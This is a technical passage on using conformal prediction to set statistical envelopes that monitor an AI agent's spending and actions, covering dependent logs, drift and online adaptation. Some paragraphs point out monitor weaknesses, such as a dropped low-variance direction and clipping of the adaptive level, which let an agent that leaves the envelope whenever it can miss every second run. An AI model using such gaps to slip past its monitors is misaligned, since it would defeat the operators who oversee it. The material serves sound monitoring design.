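These formulas allow for the worst possible distribution. The actual error is usually much smaller, but an operator with 199 runs can't rely on that. With 1,000 candidate sets and a target of 90%, the operator is guaranteed a probability of only 57%.

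A variant allows error in the set's volume instead of its probability. It requires the set to contain at least a share 1−α+φ of the runs, so that, with probability at least 1−δ, the set's true probability is at least 1−α. Its volume can be as large as that of the smallest candidate whose true probability is at least 1−α+2φ. Scott and Nowak developed this kind of adjustment because the original rule tends to choose sets that are too small, which their experiments confirmed.

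### Why the class of sets has to be restricted

If any set is allowed, the smallest one that contains 90% of the past runs is a collection of isolated points, one for each of those runs. It has no volume, and if runs vary continuously, it will almost surely miss every future run. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) restricts its search to sets of limited complexity for this reason.

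Calibration on fresh runs would restore the coverage but not the optimal size. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Volume Optimality in Conformal Prediction with Structured Prediction Sets*, proved that a distribution-free method can't come close to the smallest volume for every distribution, except in a trivial way. For example, suppose total spending, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed. Any set with 90% coverage then has length at least 0.90. Now suppose spending takes one of a billion values, scattered at random over the same interval. The smallest set consists of those values and has length zero. A sample of 199 runs looks the same in both cases, so a method that covers 90% in the first case must return a set of about the same length in the second.

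Gao and colleagues therefore compare their sets only with unions of at most k intervals. Under this restriction, the smallest possible volume is nearly the same for the two distributions in the example, because a few short intervals cannot hold 90% of a billion scattered values. Their algorithm finds a short union of k intervals that contains the required share of the data. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller problems. For any distribution, the volume of the resulting set is close to the smallest that k intervals can achieve.

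Allowing more than one interval makes the envelope smaller when an agent has distinct habits. Suppose it makes a small fix for about $1 or rewrites a module for about $9, equally often, and each cost is Gaussian with a standard deviation of $0.20. The shortest single interval with 90% coverage is about $8.50 long, and almost no runs fall in most of it. Two intervals with the same coverage have a total length of about $1.32. They also exclude a $5 run, which would be very unusual for this agent.

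### Fitting a shape and then calibrating it

The guarantee of Scott and Nowak covers both size and coverage, but it allows coverage to fall short by a tolerance that is often large. The conformal guarantee allows no such shortfall on average, but it does not limit the size. An operator can combine the two approaches:

1. Fit a small set to one batch of runs, for example an ellipse around their center.
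2. Score any other run by how far the set has to grow or shrink around its center for its edge to reach that run.
3. Take the usual conformal threshold from the scores of separate calibration runs.
4. Scale the fitted set by this threshold.

Calibration changes the size of the set but not its shape, so a poor fit in step 1 makes the envelope larger without reducing its coverage. In the Gaussian example, with enough calibration runs to set the threshold exactly, the areas are as follows.

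| Shape fitted in step 1 | Area after calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse with the correct correlation, 0.9 | 6.3 | 90% |
| Square | 12.9 | 90% |
| Circle | 16.5 | 90% |
| Ellipse with the wrong sign, −0.9 | 70 | 90% |

With the correct ellipse and 199 calibration runs, the average area is 6.4, so calibration itself costs little.

If the density is known, there is no need to scale a fitted set. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that the optimal conformal score is then one over the density. The envelope is therefore a density level set, which contains the runs whose density is at least a calibrated threshold.

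The combined procedure also has guarantees on size. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, observe that the calibration step itself searches for the smallest volume with the shape held fixed. This lets them bound how much longer a split conformal interval is than the shortest possible one. They also change the fitting step to aim directly for short intervals. The usual criterion, a small average squared error, can favor a different predictor because a few large errors raise the average without affecting the 90th percentile.

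Fitting an ellipsoid needs more runs as the number of quantities grows. For a record of 40 numbers, the covariance matrix has 820 separate entries to estimate. If the operator has 40 or fewer runs for the fit, the estimated ellipsoid is flat in at least one direction, and a new run will almost surely lie outside it however much it is enlarged. If the runs are Gaussian, fitting to 100 of them gives an ellipsoid whose typical side is about 20% longer than if the covariance were known. With 1,000 runs, it is only 1% to 2% longer. An operator with few runs should use a simpler shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid that allows correlation only between quantities at the same step.

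### Shapes from an estimated density

Jing Lei, James Robins and Larry Wasserman combined conformal prediction with density level sets in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets* (2013). They estimate the density with a kernel estimator, which places a small bump at each past run and adds the bumps up. The envelope includes a possible next run unless its estimated density ranks among the lowest when compared with those of the past runs.

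Lei, Robins and Wasserman use full conformal prediction, which doesn't split the data. For each possible next run, the method adds that run to the past ones and estimates the density from all of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the guarantee still holds because the method treats the new run exactly like the old ones. But the operator has to repeat the estimate for every possible run. Lei, Robins and Wasserman avoid most of this work by showing that the envelope lies between two level sets of the ordinary density estimate, which are easy to compute.

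Their envelope has the stated coverage for any exchangeable runs. If the density is also smooth enough, the envelope's size approaches that of the minimum-volume set at a nearly optimal rate, but this is very slow in high dimensions. With n runs and a density with two derivatives in d dimensions, the estimation error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(4+d)). Halving the error takes about 8 times as many runs in 2 dimensions and about 4 million times as many in 40. Density estimates therefore work better on summaries of a run, such as total spending and total files, than on its full record.

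A density level set can also consist of many separate pieces. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) reports the number of convex pieces in a set alongside its coverage and volume, because sets with many pieces are harder to interpret. Such sets also make planning harder, because an operator who wants the most expensive run in the envelope may have to search every piece, but can find it quickly in an ellipsoid.

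### Learned norm balls

Between a fixed ellipsoid and a full density estimate are families of shapes with a few adjustable parameters. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, use sets of the form

‖Λ(y − f(x))‖_p ≤ r,

where x describes the task, y is the outcome, f(x) is the prediction, and Λ is a matrix that stretches and rotates the set. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 the set is an ellipsoid, and as p grows it approaches a box, possibly a slanted one. With p below 1 it has inward-curving sides and suits data in which usually only one quantity at a time is large.

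For an outcome with k components, the method minimizes the loss

−ln det Λ + k ln r + ln B_p,

where B_p is the volume of the unit ball in the p-norm, and r is the smallest radius at which the set contains the required share of the training points. The three terms add up to the logarithm of the set's volume. Minimizing the loss therefore means searching for the smallest set of this form that holds enough of the data.

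Finding the exact minimum is intractable in general, so Braun and colleagues use gradient descent, which can stop at a suboptimal solution. A neural network computes the matrix Λ from x, so the set can be larger for harder tasks. They train the predictor first, then the matrix, then both together. Conformal calibration on separate data then replaces r with a threshold that has the usual guarantee.

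They compared their method with boxes from quantile regression and with two kinds of ellipsoid, one based on the overall covariance of the errors and one on the covariance among similar cases. On nine real datasets, each with coverage targets of 90% and 99%, their sets had the smallest average volume in 16 of 18 comparisons. In synthetic data with four outcomes and skewed errors, the typical side length (the fourth root of the volume) was 6.00 for their method, 6.45 for the better ellipsoid and 7.63 for the box, so the box had about 2.6 times the volume of their set. All the methods had coverage close to the target.

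Some of the differences on real data were within the variation between repetitions. Part of the gain may also come from the predictor rather than the shape, because their method retrains the predictor to make the sets small, while the ellipsoids use the predictor from before this retraining. The method often overfitted when it allowed a different norm in each region of space and also let the shape depend on x.

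Braun and colleagues warn that minimizing volume can reduce coverage for some kinds of input. This risk applies to any minimum-volume method, because the smallest envelope that reaches the target coverage is often one that leaves out the erratic runs, as the fixed bands did with erratic pedestrians. A separate threshold for each kind of run avoids this if the operator knows the kind in advance.

### Comparing volumes in high dimensions

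Volume is a misleading measure of size for envelopes with many quantities. If each side of a 40-dimensional envelope is 10% longer than the same side of another, its volume is 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, times as large. Calling the second envelope "45 times smaller" would exaggerate the improvement, since each side is only about 9% shorter.

A better measure is the 40th root of the volume, which for a box is the geometric mean of its side lengths. In this example the ratio is 1.10. Braun and colleagues scale all their volumes this way. The units must also match, because switching 20 spending figures from dollars to cents multiplies the volume by 10⁴⁰ and its 40th root by 10.

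The typical side can still be small when one limit is too wide to be useful. If one limit in a 40-dimensional box becomes 1,000 times wider, the typical side increases by only 19%. The operator should therefore also report the actual limits, or at least the widest ones, in dollars and files.

Computing the volume can also be difficult. A common approach is to draw random points from a box around the set and count how many fall inside. This works in a few dimensions, but a 40-dimensional ball fills only about 3 parts in 10²¹ of the smallest cube around it, so the random points would almost never land in the ball. Balls and ellipsoids have exact volume formulas. For irregular sets, the operator can instead compare limits on quantities that matter, such as the highest total spending each envelope allows.

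The envelope with the smallest volume may also be the wrong one for monitoring. If the 40 scaled departures are independent Gaussian quantities, the smallest set with 90% coverage is a ball of radius 7.2, with a volume about 200,000 times smaller than that of the 90% box. But the box limits every quantity to 3.0 times its usual spread, while the ball allows one quantity to reach 7.2 times its spread if the others are exactly typical, or about 3.6 times if they vary as much as usual. The box is therefore better at detecting one very large purchase, though the ball is better at detecting runs that are slightly unusual at many steps.

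### Choosing the shape without losing coverage

Calibrating several candidate shapes and keeping the smallest envelope breaks the guarantee, just as choosing between predictors on the calibration runs does. Suppose 40 candidates are equally good, and their scores are independent and have the same distribution. With 199 calibration runs, the candidate with the smallest threshold is the one whose scores happened to be low on those runs. Its envelope covers only about 85% of future runs on average.

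Real candidate models tend to resemble one another, which reduces the loss. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, measured this loss on a protein-structure dataset with 400 candidate models, 500 calibration points and a 90% target. The best single model, which an operator could not have known in advance, had an average width of 14.01.

| How the method chooses and calibrates | Coverage | Average width |
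|---|---|---|
| Smallest interval, same data for both steps | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Same, with α reduced to allow for the worst case | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| Separate data for choosing and calibrating | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Choice that includes the possible new outcome | 89.9% | 14.18 |

A known bound on the first method's loss of coverage grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks with more calibration data. In this case, it guarantees only about 80% coverage. Reducing α to offset the bound keeps coverage at the target but makes the interval wider than necessary. With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, the interval is infinite even for two candidates.

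Splitting the data is the simplest remedy. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) splits the data left after training into three parts. It uses the first to set a provisional threshold for each score, the second to compare the resulting sets by how well they support a decision, and the third to calibrate the selected score from scratch. An operator could compare envelopes the same way, by cost or by the number of useful alarms instead of by volume.

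The main drawback of splitting the runs is a less stable threshold. Suppose the operator uses 100 of the 199 runs to choose a shape, leaving 99 for calibration. In the Gaussian example, the average area of the correct ellipse barely changes, from 6.37 to 6.43. But across calibration sets, the standard deviation of the area rises from 9% to 13% of the average, and the standard deviation of the coverage rises from 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points. At α = 0.01, the threshold is infinite with fewer than 99 calibration runs, so an operator needs at least 100 runs in total to use any for choosing a shape.

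Liang and colleagues avoid the split by applying the idea of full conformal prediction to model selection. For each possible new outcome, their method adds that outcome to the calibration data, chooses the best model on the enlarged data, and checks whether the outcome falls in that model's interval. The new point then affects the choice in the same way as the old ones, which restores exchangeability.

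This is easy to compute when the score is the absolute prediction error. The operator finds the smallest candidate threshold, then keeps every candidate for which the calibration error ranked just below its own threshold is no larger than that smallest threshold. Each kept candidate gets an interval that extends by the smallest threshold on either side of its prediction, and the envelope is the union of these intervals. If the kept candidates make similar predictions, the envelope is only slightly larger than the uncorrected interval.

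Sometimes the best shape depends on the task, for example an ellipse for routine fixes and two separate regions for larger jobs. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) lets the shape vary in this way without losing coverage, provided the selection rule doesn't use the calibration runs. The method ranks each calibration run under the shape the rule assigns to it, then calibrates on these ranks, which are comparable across shapes even when the scores are not.

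## Calibrating on dependent or slowly changing records

Calibrating on whole runs handles dependence only if the agent produces many separate runs. A maintenance agent that keeps its memory and works through one endless queue of jobs produces a single long log. The operator can cut this log into stretches of 20 steps, treat each stretch as a run and score it by its largest error. But neighboring stretches often belong to the same job, so their scores are not exchangeable. Barber and Pananjady explain why split conformal prediction often loses little coverage on such records anyway.

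### What dependence costs

Barber and Pananjady's result is easiest to use for a stationary record, in which all stretches of a given length have the same joint distribution. In a dependent record, swapping the new score with an old one is easy to detect, because neither score fits its new neighbors. They therefore move whole pieces of the record and leave a gap where the pieces meet.

For each position k, they compare two shortened sequences, each with τ scores missing. One keeps the original order and ends with the new score. The other puts a later piece before an earlier one and ends with the k-th score. With 10 scores, k = 3 and τ = 5, the sequences are

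(S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀) and (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃).

The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of these two sequences. Each sequence has a piece of two scores and a piece of three, separated by five steps of the record. If dependence fades within five steps, the two pieces are nearly independent in both sequences and the coefficient is close to zero.

Let Ψ(τ) be the average of this coefficient over all positions k. For a score that the operator fixed on other data, Barber and Pananjady prove that

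coverage ≥ 1 − α − [τ/(n+1) + Ψ(τ)] for every τ from 0 to n.

The term τ/(n+1) arises because removing τ scores shifts the rank of the new score by at most τ places. Only the proof removes scores, so the operator runs the ordinary method on all the data and gets the best bound that any τ provides.

A more familiar measure of dependence is the mixing coefficient β(τ). It is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the parts of the record before and after a gap of τ steps and the product of their marginal distributions. A record is β-mixing if β(τ) goes to zero as the gap grows. For stationary records, Ψ(τ) is at most 2β(τ). The loss of coverage is therefore at most about t/n, where t is the mixing time, the gap at which β becomes negligible.

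This explains why the loss looked proportional to t/n in the moving-average simulation. Two parts of that record separated by t steps share no random shocks, so β(t) is zero and the loss is at most t/(n+1).

Suppose that parts of the maintenance log with at least 20 steps between them are independent. The operator cuts the log into 199 stretches of 20 steps. Adjacent stretches may be dependent, but any two with another stretch between them are independent, so τ = 1 is enough. Coverage of the next stretch is at least 0.90 − 1/200, or 0.895.

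The bound can be tightened only by a limited factor, because Barber and Pananjady construct stationary records on which the loss is at least (1−α)/4 of the bound, or 22.5% of it at α = 0.10. They also show that, without ties, coverage exceeds its usual value by no more than the same bound, so dependence doesn't make the envelope much too cautious.

Two common practices add to the loss. If each forecast uses the previous L entries of the record, the scores overlap in the data they use, and the numerator of the bound includes L as well as τ. With 2,000 entries and L = 20, this adds about one percentage point to the loss. If the operator trains the predictor on the first part of the same record, the earliest calibration scores depend on the training data. The bound then includes a second gap after the training data, but at α = 0.10 each step of that gap adds only a tenth as much to the loss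 as a step of the first gap.

### The earlier, slower bound

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues had already shown in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) that ordinary split conformal prediction works on β-mixing records. They prove that the share of calibration scores below a given level is probably close to the true probability, and that later data are nearly independent of the training data. Barber and Pananjady put the resulting loss of coverage at about √(t/n), up to logarithmic factors. With t = 10 and n = 1,000, this older bound is 0.10, while the newer bound of t/n is 0.01. Quadrupling the record's length halves the older bound and divides the newer one by four.

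Calibration-conditional coverage still varies at the slower rate, of order √(t/n), from one calibration set to another. The newer bound describes the average over calibration sets, in which these variations largely cancel. Oliveira and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the share of future outcomes inside the envelope is close to the target.

The operator can't learn t from either analysis. The correlation between scores at different distances can serve as a rough guide, but scores can be uncorrelated and still dependent. The operator also can't detect dependence that lasts longer than the record. Such dependence is harmless in at least one case, when a single coin toss fixes the agent's version for every run. β(τ) then stays large, but the runs are exchangeable, so the switch coefficients are zero and no coverage is lost.

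### Methods designed for time series

Other methods change the procedure to suit dependent data. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, shift the record in blocks so that most neighboring entries stay together. Suppose the log has 3,980 steps and the operator wants to cover the next 20:

1. Choose a candidate for the next 20 steps and append it to the log.
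2. Fit the model to all 4,000 steps and compute the error at each one.
3. Score the last 20 errors, for example by the largest.
4. Shift the errors by 20 steps at a time, moving those that drop off one end to the other, and score the last 20 after each shift. This gives 200 scores, including the original.
5. Keep the candidate if more than a share α of the 200 scores are at least as large as the original.

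The envelope is the set of all candidates that pass. If the fitting method ignores the order of the data, each candidate needs only one fit. Otherwise, each shift needs a separate fit. The number of candidates is the larger problem, since ten possible values at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ combinations. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that the operator can instead fit the model once on an early part of the log and shift only the rest. With blocks of 20 steps, this is the same as split conformal prediction on stretches of 20 steps.

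Block permutation has exact coverage if the data are exchangeable. For dependent data, its guarantee requires the fitted model's scores to be close to the true model's scores, a requirement that split conformal prediction does not have. The bound on the coverage error shrinks slowly as the two sets of scores get closer. If they differ by 0.01 and the true model's scores have a density of at most 1, this difference alone contributes 0.46 to the bound.

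Chen Xu and Yao Xie introduced a method that needs less computation, EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals), in *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020). It fits many models, each to a random resample of the data, and predicts every past outcome using only the models that did not train on it. The errors of these predictions serve as calibration scores, so no data have to be set aside. As new outcomes arrive, EnbPI replaces the oldest errors with the newest without refitting the models. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes the loss of the finite-sample guarantee as the tradeoff. A modified version has a finite-sample guarantee for exchangeable data, but only for coverage of 1−2α, which is 80% for α = 0.10.

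According to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), a major limitation of EnbPI is that its intervals have the same width for every input. Suppose an agent alternates between long calm periods and equally long busy ones, and the error in forecasting its spending is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of $0.20 in calm periods and $1.00 in busy ones. A fixed-width interval with 90% overall coverage extends $1.28 on either side of the forecast. It contains practically every outcome in calm periods but only 80% in busy ones.

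Recent errors show which kind of period the agent is in. SPCI, from *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2022), uses them in a quantile regression that predicts a quantile of the next error and is refitted at every step. In the example, a perfect regression would predict $0.33 in calm periods and $1.64 in busy ones, which gives 90% coverage in both. The average prediction would be $0.99.

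MultiDimSPCI, the ellipsoid method from Xu and colleagues, does the same for several quantities at once. The covariance of past errors determines the ellipsoid's shape, and a quantile regression on past scores sets its radius. If the errors hardly vary in some direction, the method drops that direction from the score to keep the computation stable, so someone monitoring an agent would miss a large departure along it. The method also uses the smallest region between two nested ellipsoids, which can exclude the runs closest to the forecast unless the inner radius is fixed at zero.

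| Method | What it refits | What it assumes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Nothing | Stationary, β-mixing record | Finite-sample, with a loss of about t/n |
| Block permutation | The model, for each candidate | Exchangeable data, or a strongly mixing record and nearly ideal scores | Exact for exchangeable data, otherwise approximate |
| EnbPI | Nothing, but it replaces old errors | Stationary, strongly mixing errors and a predictor that converges to the truth | Asymptotic |
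| SPCI | The quantile regression, at each step | Estimated quantiles that converge to the true ones | Asymptotic |
| MultiDimSPCI | The quantile regression, at each step | Stationary, strongly mixing noise with limits on its tails | Finite-sample bound on the coverage gap, with high probability |

Strong mixing is a weaker condition than β-mixing. It limits only the dependence between any one event before the gap and any one event after it.

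An operator can combine an adaptive width with the guarantee in the first row. To do this, the operator trains the quantile regression on the first part of the record and then keeps it fixed, divides each later error by its predicted quantile, and calibrates these ratios in the usual way. The regression is now part of a score that uses the previous L entries, so the bound of Barber and Pananjady applies even if the regression is poor.

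### Giving recent runs more weight

The guarantees for dependent records mostly assume that the record is stationary. If the agent slowly changes, old runs become misleading, and Barber and colleagues reduce their influence with fixed weights. The method changes only how the operator computes the threshold:

1. Give each calibration run a weight between 0 and 1, without looking at the scores, and give the new run a weight of 1.
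2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Take as the threshold the smallest calibration score for which the runs scoring no higher have a total weight of at least 1−α. If there is none, the threshold is infinite.

With equal weights of 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. The loss of coverage is at most the weighted sum of the distances dᵢ, where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when run i and the new run are swapped. To prove this, we pick one of the n+1 runs at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Its score lies within the weighted threshold with probability at least 1−α. If we picked run i, swapping it with the new run changes this probability by at most dᵢ, and averaging over the choice of run gives the bound. The proof only works if no old run weighs more than the new one, so weights can't exceed 1.

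If the runs are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so weighting them unnecessarily doesn't reduce the guaranteed coverage. If the runs are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between run i and the new run, because the swap changes the distribution at two positions.

Suppose the runs are independent and their distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 in total variation from one run to the next. With 1,000 equally weighted past runs, the average distance between their distributions and the new run's is at most about 0.05. The possible loss of coverage is twice that average, so the guaranteed coverage drops from 0.90 to about 0.80. If the weights instead shrink by a factor of 0.99 per run into the past, the possible loss is only about 0.02.

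| Factor per run | Largest possible loss | Effective sample size | α below which the threshold is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 0.100 | 1,001 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 0.084 | 925 | 0.0016 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 199 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 39 | 0.05 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that the weighted sample, here including the new run, is worth. As this number falls, the threshold varies more from one calibration set to another. With a factor of 0.99, the weights add up to less than 100 however long the record is, so an operator who wants 99% coverage always gets an infinite threshold.

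Drift of this size is hard to confirm from the record. The first and last 500 runs differ by 0.05 on average, so drift could raise the frequency of some event from 50% to 55% between the two halves, but the standard error of that difference is about 3 percentage points. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights, and they leave the optimal choice open. Their advice is reasonable, but stating a guaranteed coverage still requires assuming a drift rate.

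Decaying weights are less useful after a sudden change. If the change happened k runs ago and nothing has changed since, a decay factor of 0.99 limits the loss of coverage to 0.99ᵏ, which is 0.37 after 100 runs and 0.05 after 300. If the operator knows when the change happened, such as when a developer replaced the model inside the agent, it's better to give all earlier runs a weight of zero. At α = 0.10, the threshold is then infinite until there are 9 new runs.

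Barber and colleagues tested a factor of 0.99 on simulated data and on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They used the full conformal method with a target coverage of 90%.

| What gives more weight to recent data | Gradual drift: coverage (width) | Two abrupt changes: coverage (width) | Electricity: coverage (width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% (3.73) | 83.5% (5.99) | 85.2% (0.565) |
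| Calibration | 88.8% (4.29) | 88.4% (6.83) | 89.0% (0.606) |
| Calibration and predictor | 90.7% (3.45) | 90.6% (4.13) | 89.3% (0.527) |

Weighting the calibration data restores most of the coverage but widens the intervals, because the predictor still fits outdated data. If the predictor also favors recent data, the intervals are narrower than the original ones. They are too wide just after an abrupt change, because the calibration data still include the large errors the predictor made before it adapted.

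Calibrating on a record that is both dependent and drifting remains difficult. As Barber and Pananjady note, swapping a single run with the new one can greatly change the joint distribution when neighboring runs depend on each other. The bound for weighted runs may then guarantee almost nothing. Switch coefficients stay small under short-range dependence but become large when the distribution drifts. Oliveira and colleagues sketch an extension to nonstationary mixing records.

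### Margins for a bounded change

Weights help only if some past runs resemble the next one. An operator who expects a change that no run reflects yet, such as a price rise next month, can enlarge the envelope in advance. It should then have the required coverage under every distribution within some distance of the old distribution. These distributions form a ball, and the distance is its radius.

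For a total variation ball of radius ρ, the operator calibrates at 1−α+ρ instead of 1−α. In the example with 199 runs, a radius of 0.05 moves the threshold from the 180th smallest score to the 190th. If ρ is at least α, the threshold is infinite.

Total variation distance doesn't depend on how far outcomes move. If a service that always cost $1.50 now always costs $1.51, the distance between the old and new price distributions is 1, the maximum. Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is at most ε if this can be done without moving any probability farther than ε. If the score distribution changes by at most ε in this distance, adding ε to the threshold is enough to preserve coverage.

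Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow both kinds of change at once. In a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, a share ρ of the outcomes may change arbitrarily and the rest may move by at most ε. The largest possible (1−α)-quantile in this ball is

(1−α+ρ)-quantile of the old scores + ε.

The operator can sometimes work out ε and ρ from what will change. Suppose prices may rise by up to $0.10 per step, and the usual spread of spending is at least $0.50 at every step. No score can then rise by more than 0.2, so the threshold of 2.4 becomes 2.6. If one task in twenty will also be of a new kind, the threshold is the 190th smallest score plus 0.2. This assumes that higher prices don't change what the agent does.

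Without such knowledge, the radius is much harder to justify. In tests on images, Aolaritei and colleagues added noise to the pixels and changed a known share of the labels, so they could set ρ to that share. To set ε, they needed to know how strongly the noise can affect the score. The theoretical limit was too loose to be useful, so they picked a smaller factor that worked in practice. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, they tried a range of values for both parameters. The best combinations reached 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible labels in each set. But finding them requires labeled photographs from the new locations, and someone who has those photographs could recalibrate directly.

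An operator could also set the radius from past changes, by comparing the scores of consecutive months and using the largest difference. If 19 past changes and the next one are exchangeable, the next is the largest with probability at most 1/20, so the operator has to add 1/20 to α. The operator must also estimate the differences from limited data. The guarantee requires only the largest gap between the two months' cumulative distributions of scores, but with 199 runs a month, sampling error in either distribution can reach nearly 0.10 at 95% confidence. A total variation margin of that size would use up all of α.

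*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) separates a change in the mix of tasks from a change in how the agent handles a given task. The operator can estimate the first from the new task descriptions alone, before any new run has finished, and correct for it with likelihood-ratio weights. Only the second needs a ball, which can be smaller than one that covers both changes. The operator still has to assume its radius, because task descriptions don't show how the agent will now respond to them.

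In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) make the ball smaller by centering it on scores generated for the current surroundings, so it has to cover only the difference between generated and real scores. They train a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on records from several kinds of surroundings. Given an observable quantity such as traffic density, the model generates the prediction errors typical of it. A car can then measure the current traffic, generate fresh calibration scores and compute a threshold from them.

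Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know this difference without prior knowledge. They estimate it either from a few real runs in the new environment or from the diffusion model's error on held-out data. If an environment has no data, they pool data from the most similar known environments.

They tested the method on a simulated car that shares a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They used ten versions of the corridor, shifting the other agents' destinations step by step, and trained the diffusion model on data from five of them. When the car planned its whole path at the start, calibrating on the old data led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on generated data without a margin led to some. With either estimate of the margin, coverage met the 90% target in all ten versions. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was too low,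 so a lack of collisions is not good evidence that an envelope is valid.

The five versions without training data lay between or right next to the others, so the results don't show how well the method works in unfamiliar surroundings. The formula for the margin based on held-out data bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root mean square of the movement, but the experiments use the margin as the radius of an ∞-Wasserstein ball. A small 2-Wasserstein distance doesn't imply a small ∞-Wasserstein distance. If 1% of the scores move by 1 and the rest stay put, the first is at most 0.1, while the second can be 1.

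A Lévy–Prokhorov ball avoids the problem. If the root mean square movement is at most w, then at most a share (w/ε)² of the scores can move farther than ε. With w = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this bound is 4%. At α = 0.10, the operator would calibrate at 94% instead of 90% and add 0.5 to the threshold.

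## Adjusting the envelope online as behavior drifts

Weights and margins both require an assumption about how fast or how far the agent will drift. An operator who learns the outcome of each run before issuing the next envelope can instead correct for drift as it appears. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method for this that widens the envelope after a miss and narrows it after a hit, which gives long-run coverage for any sequence of runs.

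### The update rule

The method keeps a running level αₜ, which takes the place of α when the operator computes the threshold for run t. After the run, the operator updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if run t left its envelope and 0 if it stayed inside, and γ is a positive step size. The first level, α₁, is usually set to α.

The maintenance agent has 199 calibration runs, with α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05. The level starts at 0.10, so the first threshold is the 180th smallest score. If the first run is a hit, the level rises by 0.05 × 0.10 to 0.105, and the next threshold is the 179th smallest score. If it is a miss, the level falls by 0.05 × 0.90 to 0.055, and the next threshold is the 189th smallest score. One miss cancels nine hits because a 90% envelope should produce one miss for every nine hits.

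The level can leave the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the envelope contains every possible run, and at 1 or above it is empty. The operator can refit the predictor or replace old calibration scores with recent ones at any time, because the guarantee doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

### Why the average holds for any sequence

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the level is at or below 0, the envelope contains everything, so the next run is a hit and the level rises. The level can therefore drop below 0 only from above 0, and because no step is longer than γ, it can't fall below −γ. Likewise, it can't exceed 1 + γ, because an empty envelope always misses, which lowers the level.

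The second step adds up all T updates. The intermediate levels cancel, leaving only the first and the last. If M is the number of misses and α′ is the level after the last update, then

α′ − α₁ = γ(αT − M), so M/T − α = (α₁ − α′)/(γT).

Since α′ lies between −γ and 1 + γ,

|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This argument is arithmetic on a list of hits and misses and uses no probability, so it holds however the list was produced. The identity still holds if an agent changes its own later tasks or reacts to the envelope, although this changes which runs miss.

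Suppose the agent leaves the envelope whenever it can. Its first three runs are misses, which push the level from 0.10 to −0.035. The envelope then contains everything for eight runs, until the level climbs back to 0.005. The agent misses again, the level drops to −0.04, and the next nine envelopes contain everything. This cycle repeats, so exactly one run in ten is a miss from then on.

An operator can lose this guarantee by restricting the level to between 0 and 1. After a miss, the level then returns to 0 instead of falling to −0.04, so a single hit raises it to 0.005 and the same agent can miss every second run.

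Applying the rule also requires knowing whether each run was a hit, so missing outcomes are a separate problem. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule to one case of missing outcomes, where an agent gets feedback only about the options it selects.

### What the guarantee is worth

With α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, which is useful after 1,000 updates but nearly useless after 50. The table also gives the exact range of miss counts that a sequence of runs can produce.

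| Updates | Bound on the error in average miscoverage | Misses expected at 10% | Possible number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 5 | 0 to 7 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 20 | 2 to 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 82 to 102 |

The bound is much tighter for too many misses than for too few. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, proves that when α₁ = α, the number of misses never exceeds αT by more than α/γ + 1 − α, which is 2.9 here. After 50 updates, excess misses can add at most about 0.06 to the average. The figure of 0.38 therefore describes an envelope that is too wide.

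This better bound counts from the first run, when the level is still at α. After a long calm period, the level can be much higher. If the agent stays inside the envelope for 180 runs in a row, the level reaches 1 and the envelope is empty. If the agent then becomes erratic, it can fall outside 23 times in a row before the envelope contains everything again. The earlier good average does not protect an operator who starts relying on the envelope when the agent becomes erratic.

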